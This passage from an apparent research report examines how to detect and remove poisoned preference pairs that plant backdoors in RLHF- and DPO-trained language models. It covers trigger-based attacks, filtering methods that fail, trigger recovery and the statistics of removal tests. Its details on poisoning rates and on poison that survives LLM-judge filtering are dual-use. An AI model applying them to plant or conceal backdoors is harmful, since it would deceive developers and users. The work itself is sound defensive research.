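In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured how well such behaviour stays hidden. They altered 3% of Anthropic's preference data so that models trained on it with DPO would mention a chosen name whenever the prompt ended with a certain short sentence. When the name was Starbucks, Qwen1.5 14B mentioned it in 97.5% of its responses to triggered prompts and about 0.4% of its responses to ordinary ones. A model trained the same way on clean data never mentioned it. Someone reading 100 ordinary responses from the poisoned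 model would have had a 31% chance of finding any mention of Starbucks, and a single mention would hardly have looked like an attack.

These figures also show why an influence score based on ordinary prompts would fail. Some 4,800 poisoned pairs together produce the difference between the poisoned and the clean model. That difference is about 260 times smaller on ordinary prompts than on triggered ones, so each pair's share would probably be too small to distinguish from noise.

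Most of the 22 backdoored models stayed within two percentage points of their clean versions on ordinary prompts, but Llama 2 13B differed by 16 points on the Starbucks test. A routine comparison with an earlier checkpoint could reveal a difference that large.

What an auditor can do depends on what is already known:

| The auditor knows | Target function | Ways to search |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour and the trigger | The behaviour on triggered prompts | Text search, then influence scores |
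| Only the behaviour | The behaviour on ordinary prompts, where it rarely appears | Checking labels, or recovering the trigger |
| Neither | None | Looking for statistical anomalies |

If the trigger is a known, fixed string, a text search finds every prompt that contains it. Influence scores are more useful for triggers that vary. *GREAT* (2025), for example, studies RLHF backdoors that also respond to triggers absent from the poisoned data.

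### Checking labels against a known behaviour

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has planted harmful behaviour but doesn't know the trigger. In each poisoned pair, the more harmful response is the chosen one, so the auditor could use a reward model trained on trusted data to look for such labels.

If a trusted reward model flagged every pair whose label it disagreed with, only roughly one in eight flagged pairs would be poisoned. This estimate assumes that 5% of the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data are poisoned, and that the model ignores the trigger and ranks 74% of ordinary pairs correctly, as Rando and Tramèr's models did. It would flag about 1,570 of the 2,127 poisoned pairs, but also about 10,500 clean ones.

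The prompts would be more informative. For any phrase, the auditor could count how often the trusted model agrees with the labels of the pairs whose prompts contain it. Agreement should be around 74% for an ordinary phrase and around 26% for the trigger. Even with 42 poisoned pairs, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the trigger should stand out among thousands of phrases. None of the studies discussed here tests this method, and it would work less well against a trigger that varies. Related evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that language-model judges and checks for unusual word frequencies stop standard poisoning attacks.

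*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) judges the pairs by activity inside the reward model instead of by its final score. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 64 at a time from 16,384. Many of these features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as refusing to give illegal guidance. The reward models were Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 pairs from two public safety datasets.

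For each feature $i$, Shi and colleagues compared its total activation on all the chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with its total on all the rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest $|s_i|$ for their relevance to safety, and the researchers used 32 features with the top rating. Those with positive $s_i$ form the safe set $S^+$, and those with negative $s_i$ the unsafe set $S^-$. The score of a preference pair is

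$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{\Phi(y_r)}{|y_r|}, \qquad \Phi(y) = \sum_{i\in S^+} h_i(y) - \sum_{i\in S^-} h_i(y)$$

where $h_i(y)$ is the feature's total activation on one response and $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. A high score means that the chosen response looks much safer than the rejected one. A very low score means the reverse, as one would expect from a poisoned or mislabelled pair.

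To test the scores, Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Labels flipped | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
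| Largest reward margins | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| Highest SAFER scores | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

Without flips, the model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat. Flipping the pairs with the highest SAFER scores lowered the safety score most and left the chat score almost unchanged, which suggests that SAFER scores identify pairs that matter specifically for safety.

Choosing pairs by reward margin clearly made a difference here, unlike in Rando and Tramèr's oracle test. It lowered safety accuracy by 1.5 to 15 points more than random flips did, at every rate and in both models. This is probably because Shi and colleagues used no trigger. Without one, random flips had almost no effect on safety, so better selection had plenty of room to lower it further. The failure of reward margins may therefore be specific to backdoors. Shi and colleagues trained no policies, so it is unclear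 whether the advantage would persist after PPO.

The more relevant experiment for finding bad data removed the lowest-scoring pairs. Removing 4% raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Random removal changed the smaller model's accuracy by up to 1.1 points, so the improvement is probably real but small. Ranking pairs by GPT-4o-mini's own scores worked less well, reaching at most 92.8% on the smaller model. The pairs all came from the original datasets, so the experiment tested removing ordinary labelling errors, not planted poison.

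Some low-scoring pairs also have correct labels. In one pair, the user asked how to "poison the atmosphere in a story". The chosen response gave writing advice, while the rejected one treated the question as one about harming someone and refused. The pair scored −1.39 because the refusal looked safer. Removing all such pairs could teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

The method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but the auditor has to name the behaviour before choosing the features. It also relies on the suspect reward model's activations, so it could have the problem described earlier for rollout scores whose targets inherit a poisoned reward. If 5% of the pairs were poisoned, the other 95% would probably still determine which features count as safe, and the poisoned pairs should then get low scores, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

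*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but to detect altered inputs to a finished reward model. A classifier uses the differences between two responses' features to predict whether something in the input has reversed their ranking. The alterations include backdoor triggers, paraphrases, and misleading phrases added to the responses. Normal and altered inputs were easy to separate by these features and almost impossible to separate by the raw activations. However, the classifier learns from known altered examples, so an auditor can't use it to find the first trigger. Once an auditor has found one, a similar classifier might help find variants of it in the training prompts, though that would need testing.

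### Recovering the trigger from the model

A recovered trigger would supply the missing target function. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a public contest to find the triggers in five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They had trained each model with RLHF on data poisoned with a different trigger. Contestants had the models, the original preference data and a clean reward model. They submitted one string per model, and the organisers added it to every question in a private test set. An entry's score was the sum of the five models' average rewards, so a lower score meant more harmful responses.

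The models without any trigger scored 12.0, and the planted triggers scored −37.7. The best of the 12 valid entries scored −33.4, covering 91% of that gap. The next two covered 84% and 65%, and five covered less than a quarter. The second-place entry recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

These results are probably better than an auditor could expect. The two best entries compared the five models to find tokens whose internal representations had changed unusually. An auditor rarely has several models trained from the same starting point with different poison. The organisers also poisoned 25% of the data, five times the rate at which Rando and Tramèr's attack began to work, and left lower rates to future research. However, an auditor with the poisoned training data has an advantage over the contestants, because a fixed trigger appears in the prompts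 themselves.

One winning string worked better than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. Searching the dataset for such a string would find no poisoned pairs, though the string might still be a useful target for influence scores. If the string is an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that makes even an unpoisoned model misbehave, the scores would point to unrelated data. An auditor should therefore try a recovered string on a clean model before using it. It also helps to compare the string with random ones, which lowered the average reward of one contest model from 2.78 to −0.50.

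An inexact trigger can reveal some of the planted behaviour. In another test by Fu and colleagues, the original trigger cut Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score by 48 points, and six paraphrases of it cut the score by between 2 and 19. The researchers also trained models to be unhelpful when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, but not 2022 or 2023. The models were also unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which never appeared in training. Fu and colleagues regard this as a sign that backdoors are hard to detect. It also means that an auditor doesn't have to guess the exact wording, provided the test measures small changes in behaviour.

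### Searching for anomalies without a target

An auditor who knows neither the behaviour nor the trigger can only look for pairs that differ statistically from the rest. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three such methods, originally developed for image classifiers, on DPO models trained on data that was 5% poisoned.

Image classifiers amplify a trigger in their last layers because it strongly predicts the wrong label, and the spectral method relies on this. Poisoned examples lie far out along the direction in which the last layer's activations vary most, so removing the most extreme examples removes much of the poisoned data. In Mistral 7B, the poisoned pairs didn't separate from the others along this direction, even though the backdoor worked.

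Clustering the pairs by their last-layer gradients failed on the Llama model as well. The method relies on effective poison forming small, isolated groups early in training. The few clusters made up mainly of poisoned pairs had one to five examples each, too few for their removal to matter.

The third method sorts pairs by loss. Removing the 10% with the highest loss left most of the poisoned pairs in the data, no matter how the researchers had selected them. Removing pairs with low loss eliminated about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen by DPO score, but left most of those chosen at random or by gradient projection.

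Poisoned pairs have a low loss when it is measured with the model that was trained on them. Suppose a clean model scores the safe response in a pair higher by a margin of 3. After the label is flipped, the pair's loss under that model is 3.05. If the poisoned model learns the false label with the same margin, the loss falls to 0.05, so the pair looks like one of the best-labelled in the dataset. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that models trained with DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs ranked the planted response higher in nearly all of those pairs. The models produced such responses less reliably on new prompts, so a low loss on the poisoned pairs doesn't prove that the behaviour has spread.

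If high DPO scores mark pairs with unusually effective gradients, as suggested earlier, the model would also learn the flipped versions of those pairs easily, and their loss would fall. An auditor with enough trusted data to train a clean model could look for pairs with high loss under the clean model and low loss under the suspect one. This might also catch poison chosen by other methods, but Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't try the comparison.

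Even the partial success would leave many poisoned pairs in the dataset. If the low-loss filter also removed 10% of the data, it would remove about 1,280 poisoned pairs and 2,980 honest ones. The other 850 poisoned pairs would make up 2.2% of the remaining data. In the same researchers' attack experiments, poisoning 0.5% of the data, chosen by DPO score, was enough to make a Llama 2 policy harmful.

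None of the studies discussed here repeats these three tests on a reward model trained for PPO, and the results could be better or worse. The spectral method might work better because a reward model computes a single score from its last layer, which makes it more like a classifier than a policy is. Loss could work less well because developers often train reward models for only one pass over the data. A pair seen only once may not have a very low loss, even if the model has learned to respond to the trigger.

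### What remains after removing suspicious examples

A search that misses some of the poison can still be worthwhile if the effect depends strongly on how much is left. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted the frequency $f$ of the planted name with

$$\log f = a + b\,r$$

For two names and three models, $b$ ranged from 58 to 183, so each additional percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency by between 1.8 and 6.2. Under the researchers' equations, going from no poison to 0.1% would raise the frequency by only 6% to 20%. This is evidence against their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. Under the same equations, halving the poison from 3% to 1.5% would cut the frequency to between a fifteenth and two fifths of what it was.

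The fit is inaccurate at high shares of poison. For Llama 3 8B and the name Trump, it predicts a frequency of 189% at 3% poison, but the measured frequency was 86%. Once a behaviour is close to its maximum, removing part of the poison may barely reduce it. With PPO, Rando and Tramèr's random attack worked at 5% poison but not at 4%, so removing a fifth of the poisoned pairs could have been enough to stop it. Longer PPO training lowered that threshold, though, so an auditor shouldn't count on a fixed safe level.

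Filtering can reduce a trigger's effect without identifying the poisoned pairs. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of pairs that an automatic quality filter ranked highest, the trigger's effect on Llama 3 8B's helpfulness fell from 48 points to 8. They don't compare this with keeping a random 10%, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data. Two other methods almost eliminated the planted names by further training, but one required the trigger and the other required the poisoned pairs.

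Removing the suspicious-looking examples doesn't always remove the effect. Draganov and colleagues showed this with instruction-tuning data, in which each prompt has one response and no preference label. They had a model write responses under a hidden instruction to favour a subject such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, then deleted every response that mentioned the subject. Several other models fine-tuned on the remaining text still came to favour the subject.

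As a defence, the researchers then told GPT-5-mini exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, had it check each example three times, and removed any example it flagged even once. The attack still worked. It also worked when GPT-5-mini paraphrased every response. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, the researchers admit that they can't identify the poison in the data even when they know the subject.

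They did find that the effect depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, not on their number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one twice that size. Adding clean data may therefore help even when nobody can find the poisoned examples. A commenter on the post suggests that clean data would not help in the same way against a backdoor with a rare trigger, though such a trigger would be easier to find in the text.

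Nobody has shown that this kind of poison works through preference pairs. For it to work, the chosen responses would have to differ from the rejected ones in the same subtle way across many pairs, and a reward model would have to learn that difference. The risk is more direct when developers also use the chosen responses for supervised fine-tuning, as Rando and Tramèr did. When Fu and colleagues moved their attack from preference learning to supervised fine-tuning, its average success on Phi-2, a small language model, rose from 3.6% to 86.4%.

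## Checking whether the examples found really matter

An influence score predicts what would have happened without a pair, so the most direct check is to remove the pair and train again. Suppose a method names 500 preference pairs as the cause of a behaviour. The auditor deletes them, retrains the reward model, reruns PPO against it, and measures the target function $f$. The auditor then does the same with 500 pairs chosen at random and compares the averages over several runs:

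$$\text{effect of the named pairs} = \bar f(\text{named pairs removed}) - \bar f(\text{random pairs removed})$$

If the behaviour changes as much after the random deletion, the scores have added nothing.

The random pairs should resemble the identified ones in subject and length. If a method identifies only conversations about weapons, deleting them might change how the model talks about weapons just because it has less data on the subject. If developers reuse the pairs' prompts for PPO, deleting a poisoned pair can also delete a PPO prompt that contains the trigger, so they should decide in advance whether to keep those prompts. Keeping the PPO prompts fixed isolates the pair's effect through the reward model. If the chosen responses were also used in supervised fine-tuning, that stage has to be rerun too.

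None of the studies discussed here removes the preference pairs that an attribution method identifies, then retrains the reward model and reruns PPO. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed pairs and retrained the reward model, but did not run PPO. The RankPoison experiments included PPO and a random baseline, but they flipped labels instead of removing pairs.

### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test evaluates one list of pairs. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether a method's scores predict the effects of removing many different subsets. *TRAK* (2023) introduced the LDS alongside the TRAK attribution method, and *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, formally defines it. For each subset, the auditor adds up the predicted effects of removing its members, retrains without them, and records the actual change in $f$. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between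 the predicted and measured changes.

Suppose a method predicts that removing six pairs, A to F, one at a time would change the share of harmful responses by −2.0, −1.0, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.0 percentage points, respectively. The measured effects below are invented.

| Pairs removed | Predicted effect | Measured effect | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference in ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
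| A, B | −3.0 | −1.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | −2.0 | −1.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C | −1.5 | +0.2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| C, D | −0.5 | −0.6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D, E | +0.5 | +0.3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| E, F | +1.5 | +0.1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so with $n=6$ subsets

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\times 12}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{72}{210} \approx 0.66$$

That result looks good, but six subsets are too few to be strong evidence. If two rankings of $n$ subsets are unrelated, the standard error of their rank correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.45 for six subsets and 0.14 for 50. Even with 50 subsets, an LDS of about 0.2, like RL-IF's on the simulated robots, would be hard to tell from zero. Liu and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained 32 times for each.

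They needed so many repeats because noise in the measured effects lowers the LDS even when the predictions are perfect. If the true effects of the subsets have variance $V$, single runs vary around them with variance $\sigma^2$, and the auditor averages $s$ runs per subset, the highest correlation to expect is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+\sigma^2/s}}$$

If the standard deviation is 1 point between subsets and 3 points between runs, the ceiling is 0.5 with three runs per subset and 0.88 with 32. *TRAK* reports the same tendency for image classifiers, with lower LDS values for one model per subset than for an average over five.

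LDS has a more serious problem for someone looking for poison, which is that removing random subsets barely changes the share of poison in the data. If 5% of 42,537 pairs carry a backdoor, a random tenth of the dataset contains about 213 poisoned pairs, give or take 14. Removing that tenth leaves a poison share of 5.0% for practically every subset, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 percentage points. The backdoor will be almost equally strong in every retrained model, so the LDS will mostly reflect noise, however good the influence scores are. Subsets that differ in their average influence score, such as the top 2%, the next 2% and so on, would make a better test.

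### Variation between training runs

Two training runs on identical data can produce quite different policies. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models with four random seeds at three sizes. Reward model accuracy varied little across seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. But after PPO, two runs of the 1-billion-parameter model ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the starting policy. Both received a higher total reward than the other runs, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Both policies had learned to run words together into long strings without spaces. If one of these runs had occurred in a removal test, a researcher might have wrongly attributed the result to the deleted pairs.

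Reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in ways that affect PPO. The spread of scores from Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter reward model varied by about 15% between seeds. With a fixed KL penalty, scaling all the scores up by 15% shifts the balance between reward and penalty as much as weakening the penalty by about 13%. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar responses. The policy became highly tuned to the reward model used to train it, and disagreement between the reward models tended to grow during training.

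Other kinds of post-training show how much the variation depends on the task:

- *Why2Speak* (2026) ran reinforcement learning three times with the same reward and measured effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A second reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063, so the runs differed more than the two rewards did.
- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds was below 0.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7% to 1.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The order of the training settings stayed the same for every seed.
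- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found typical standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.076 in a score for political agreement, and DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. Removal tests may therefore need fewer runs in DPO than in methods with rollouts.

The number of runs an auditor needs follows from this variation. To detect a difference $d$ with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of the comparison needs about

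$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ is 3 points and removing the pairs cuts harmful responses by 5 points, six runs per arm are enough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a real estimate for a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model, which would have needed about 11 seeds per arm to establish an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 for one of 3.2 points. For very small numbers of runs the formula is somewhat optimistic.

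Each repeat should use a new seed for the reward model as well as for PPO. Running PPO three times against one reward model misses the variation between reward models that *Helping or Herding?* describes. Comparing policies at a similar KL divergence also helps, as does reporting every run, since one collapsed policy can dominate an average.

### Groups, duplicates and changes that PPO doesn't use

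LDS adds up the effects of individual examples, which assumes, as Liu and colleagues point out, that the joint effect of a subset is roughly the sum of those effects. Backdoors can badly violate this assumption. Near the 5% threshold of Rando and Tramèr's random attack, removing 100 poisoned pairs might change nothing, and removing 450 might end the attack. The auditor should test several removal sizes, because testing only a small one could make pairs that are jointly responsible look harmless.

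Duplicates produce the same problem in a simpler form. Imagine a reward model with one weight $w$, which $k$ identical pairs pull towards 1 while a penalty pulls it towards 0:

$$\min_w\; \frac{k}{2}(w-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With ten copies the weight is 0.909, and with nine it is 0.900, so removing one copy lowers it by 0.009. Adding up ten such effects gives 0.09, but removing all ten copies lowers the weight by 0.909, ten times as much.

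A method that finds five of the ten copies will look useless in a removal test, because the other five keep the weight at 0.833. Grouping near-duplicates and pairs from the same ranking, then removing whole groups, avoids this problem. The random arm then has to remove groups of the same sizes. A failed test shows only that deleting those pairs wouldn't have prevented the behaviour. They may still have contributed to it in the original run.

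Removing examples can repair the reward model without changing the policy. Deleting the 212 poisoned pairs in Rando and Tramèr's weakest attack would probably restore most of the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts, but the policy trained with the poisoned reward model was already safe. Before rerunning PPO, one can score saved rollouts with the old and new reward models, which takes little compute. If both models give almost the same score differences between responses to the same prompt, PPO is unlikely to produce a different policy, at least until it samples responses that the saved rollouts don't include.

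### What the test costs

For the 42,537 pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data, the number of training runs depends mostly on whether the auditor tests individual pairs or subsets. This number excludes the few reference runs on the complete dataset.

| Test | Reward-model runs | PPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair on its own, one seed | 42,537 | 42,537 |
| Every pair on its own, three seeds | 127,611 | 127,611 |
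| 50 subsets, three seeds | 150 | 150 |
| 50 subsets, three seeds, reward model only | 150 | 0 |
| One named list against random lists, six seeds | 12 | 12 |

If the whole pipeline takes ten hours on one machine, rerunning it once for each removed pair would take 49 years, while the 150 runs would take about two months.

Even after the 49 years, we would learn little about individual pairs. If removing a pair changes the share of harmful responses by 0.1 percentage points and runs vary by 1 point, the formula above gives 1,600 runs per arm. Liu and colleagues found the effects of single examples hard to measure, and used 256 retraining runs to estimate them on FrozenLake, one of the simplest tasks in reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues reject attribution methods based on retraining because they require too much computation for online reinforcement learning. That is a reason not to compute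 scores by retraining, but checking a finished list takes only a dozen runs.

Retraining only the reward model, rather than rerunning the full pipeline, saves most of the computation. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model for one pass over 92,858 pairs, or about 186,000 responses. They then ran PPO on a million rollouts with four updates on each, so training the policy took about 21 times as many passes over responses as training the reward model. This count excludes generating the rollouts and training the value model. In such a setup, training 150 reward models takes no more computation than running the full pipeline seven times. The saving is smaller when PPO is short, as in Rando and Tramèr's single epoch.

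A reward-model test can show that the identified pairs changed the scores, but not whether the policy ever produced the responses that gained reward, whether the KL penalty kept it from shifting toward them, or whether the pairs affected the policy through supervised fine-tuning instead. A reasonable compromise is to test all the subsets on the reward model, then run PPO only for the most suspicious subset, a random subset and the complete dataset.

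### Errors in the scores themselves

If a list fails the removal test, the auditor will want to know whether the pairs were harmless or the scores were wrong. Deng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in methods that follow a training run step by step.

| Kind of error | Source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The formula assumes a different optimizer, batch order or learning-rate schedule from the one used | Replay the training log and use the equations of the real optimizer |
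| Algorithm | Each step replaces a curve with a straight line, and the errors accumulate | Lower learning rates and shorter horizons, plus an estimate of the error for each example |
| System | Rounding and small hardware differences between runs | None, but the error was small |

Most of the configuration error came from the mismatch with AdamW described earlier. The correction reduces the example's weight in the gradient and tracks how this changes AdamW's running averages as well as the model's weights. After this correction, nearly all the remaining error came from the linear approximation of how the weights change.

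Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate that error without retraining. On two small classifiers of handwritten digits, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the weights. An auditor could use them to decide which scores to distrust, though they don't show whether a score is too high or too low. For selecting data during training, the best number of steps to look ahead rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell from 0.01 to 0.0001.

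In a reward model trained for a single pass, each pair is used in only one step, so leaving it out of that step is almost the same as removing it from the dataset. The method should therefore suit reward models better than it suits PPO. Deng and colleagues list reinforcement learning as untested, and their largest model had about 1 billion parameters. PPO would also add the sampling effect, which is not among their three kinds of error.

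Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report more pessimistic results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then looked for the training example that most influenced a harmful response. On Llama 2, DataInf's top-ranked example was harmful in 7.3% of cases, compared with 8% for a random pick. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples picked out a harmful one 97.7% of the time. In a backdoor test on Llama 2, DataInf was right in 73% of cases with one trigger but 26% with five, where only examples with the same trigger counted as correct.

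They offer three explanations: damping makes the approximate inverse Hessian nearly useless, training may not have converged, and changes in weights needn't match changes in behaviour. The first fits the earlier observation that DataInf behaves much like a plain dot product, and their results on maths problems, where the dot product was right in 98% of cases and DataInf in 99%. Kwon and colleagues had found a large gap on the same kind of data, so the benefit of the Hessian seems to depend on the setup. The evidence for the third is weaker. It is that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by the same distance, but an influence score also depends on the direction of the change.

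The main limitation of their study is that it mostly assumes the harmful examples are the influential ones and never removes them to check. This assumption favours a method based on similarity. The researchers also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and the similarity-based method did best on two of three tasks. This test shows which examples are enough to teach a task, but it doesn't show which ones the original model needed. They also used supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't apply directly to reward models.

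Compressing gradients can also add errors. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that TRAK's linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Projecting the gradients into too few dimensions can destroy that separation. The proof covers models with fewer parameters than training examples, whereas most reward models have more. Anyone who compresses gradients can still repeat the ranking with twice as many dimensions and see whether the top pairs stay the same.

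### An experiment that would settle the main question

Testing whether any score finds the pairs that matter after PPO requires a dataset in which those pairs are known. A research copy of the harmlessness data with 2,127 poisoned pairs (5%) would be suitable if the attack is just strong enough to reach the policy. The pipeline, including the supervised fine-tuned model and the PPO prompts, would stay fixed.

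Each method would rank all the pairs using only the poisoned models, since a real auditor rarely has clean ones. The methods would be reward margin, DPO score, the influence score on validation pairs, the reward model's loss on responses from before and after PPO, and the covariance method. Every method that needs a target function would get the same triggered prompts, and the final evaluation would use different ones. Two more arms, one removing random pairs and the other removing known poisoned pairs, would show the least and the most that removal can achieve.

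Every method would remove the same number of pairs at each of three sizes. The last column below shows how many of the removed pairs would have to be poisoned to reduce the poisoned share of the remaining pairs to 4%, the level at which Rando and Tramèr's attack failed.

| Pairs removed | Poisoned pairs expected by chance | Poisoned pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,063 (2.5%) | 53 | 469 (44% of those removed) |
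| 2,127 (5%) | 106 | 511 (24%) |
| 4,254 (10%) | 213 | 596 (14%) |

Seven arms at three sizes, plus the full dataset, make 22 conditions. With five seeds each, the experiment needs 110 pipeline runs, fewer than the LDS test with 50 subsets. The threshold comes from single runs and may shift, so the first step should be to confirm that, with every seed, the backdoor appears after training on the full dataset and disappears when the known poisoned examples are removed.

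The researchers would measure each reward model's margins on held-out triggered pairs, then the harmfulness of each policy's responses with and without the trigger. If removing examples by reward margin works no better than removing them at random at either stage, the negative result of the oracle test will extend to the policy. If removing examples by influence score repairs the reward model but leaves the policy harmful, the problem is in the step from rewards to behaviour, and the covariance method should do better.
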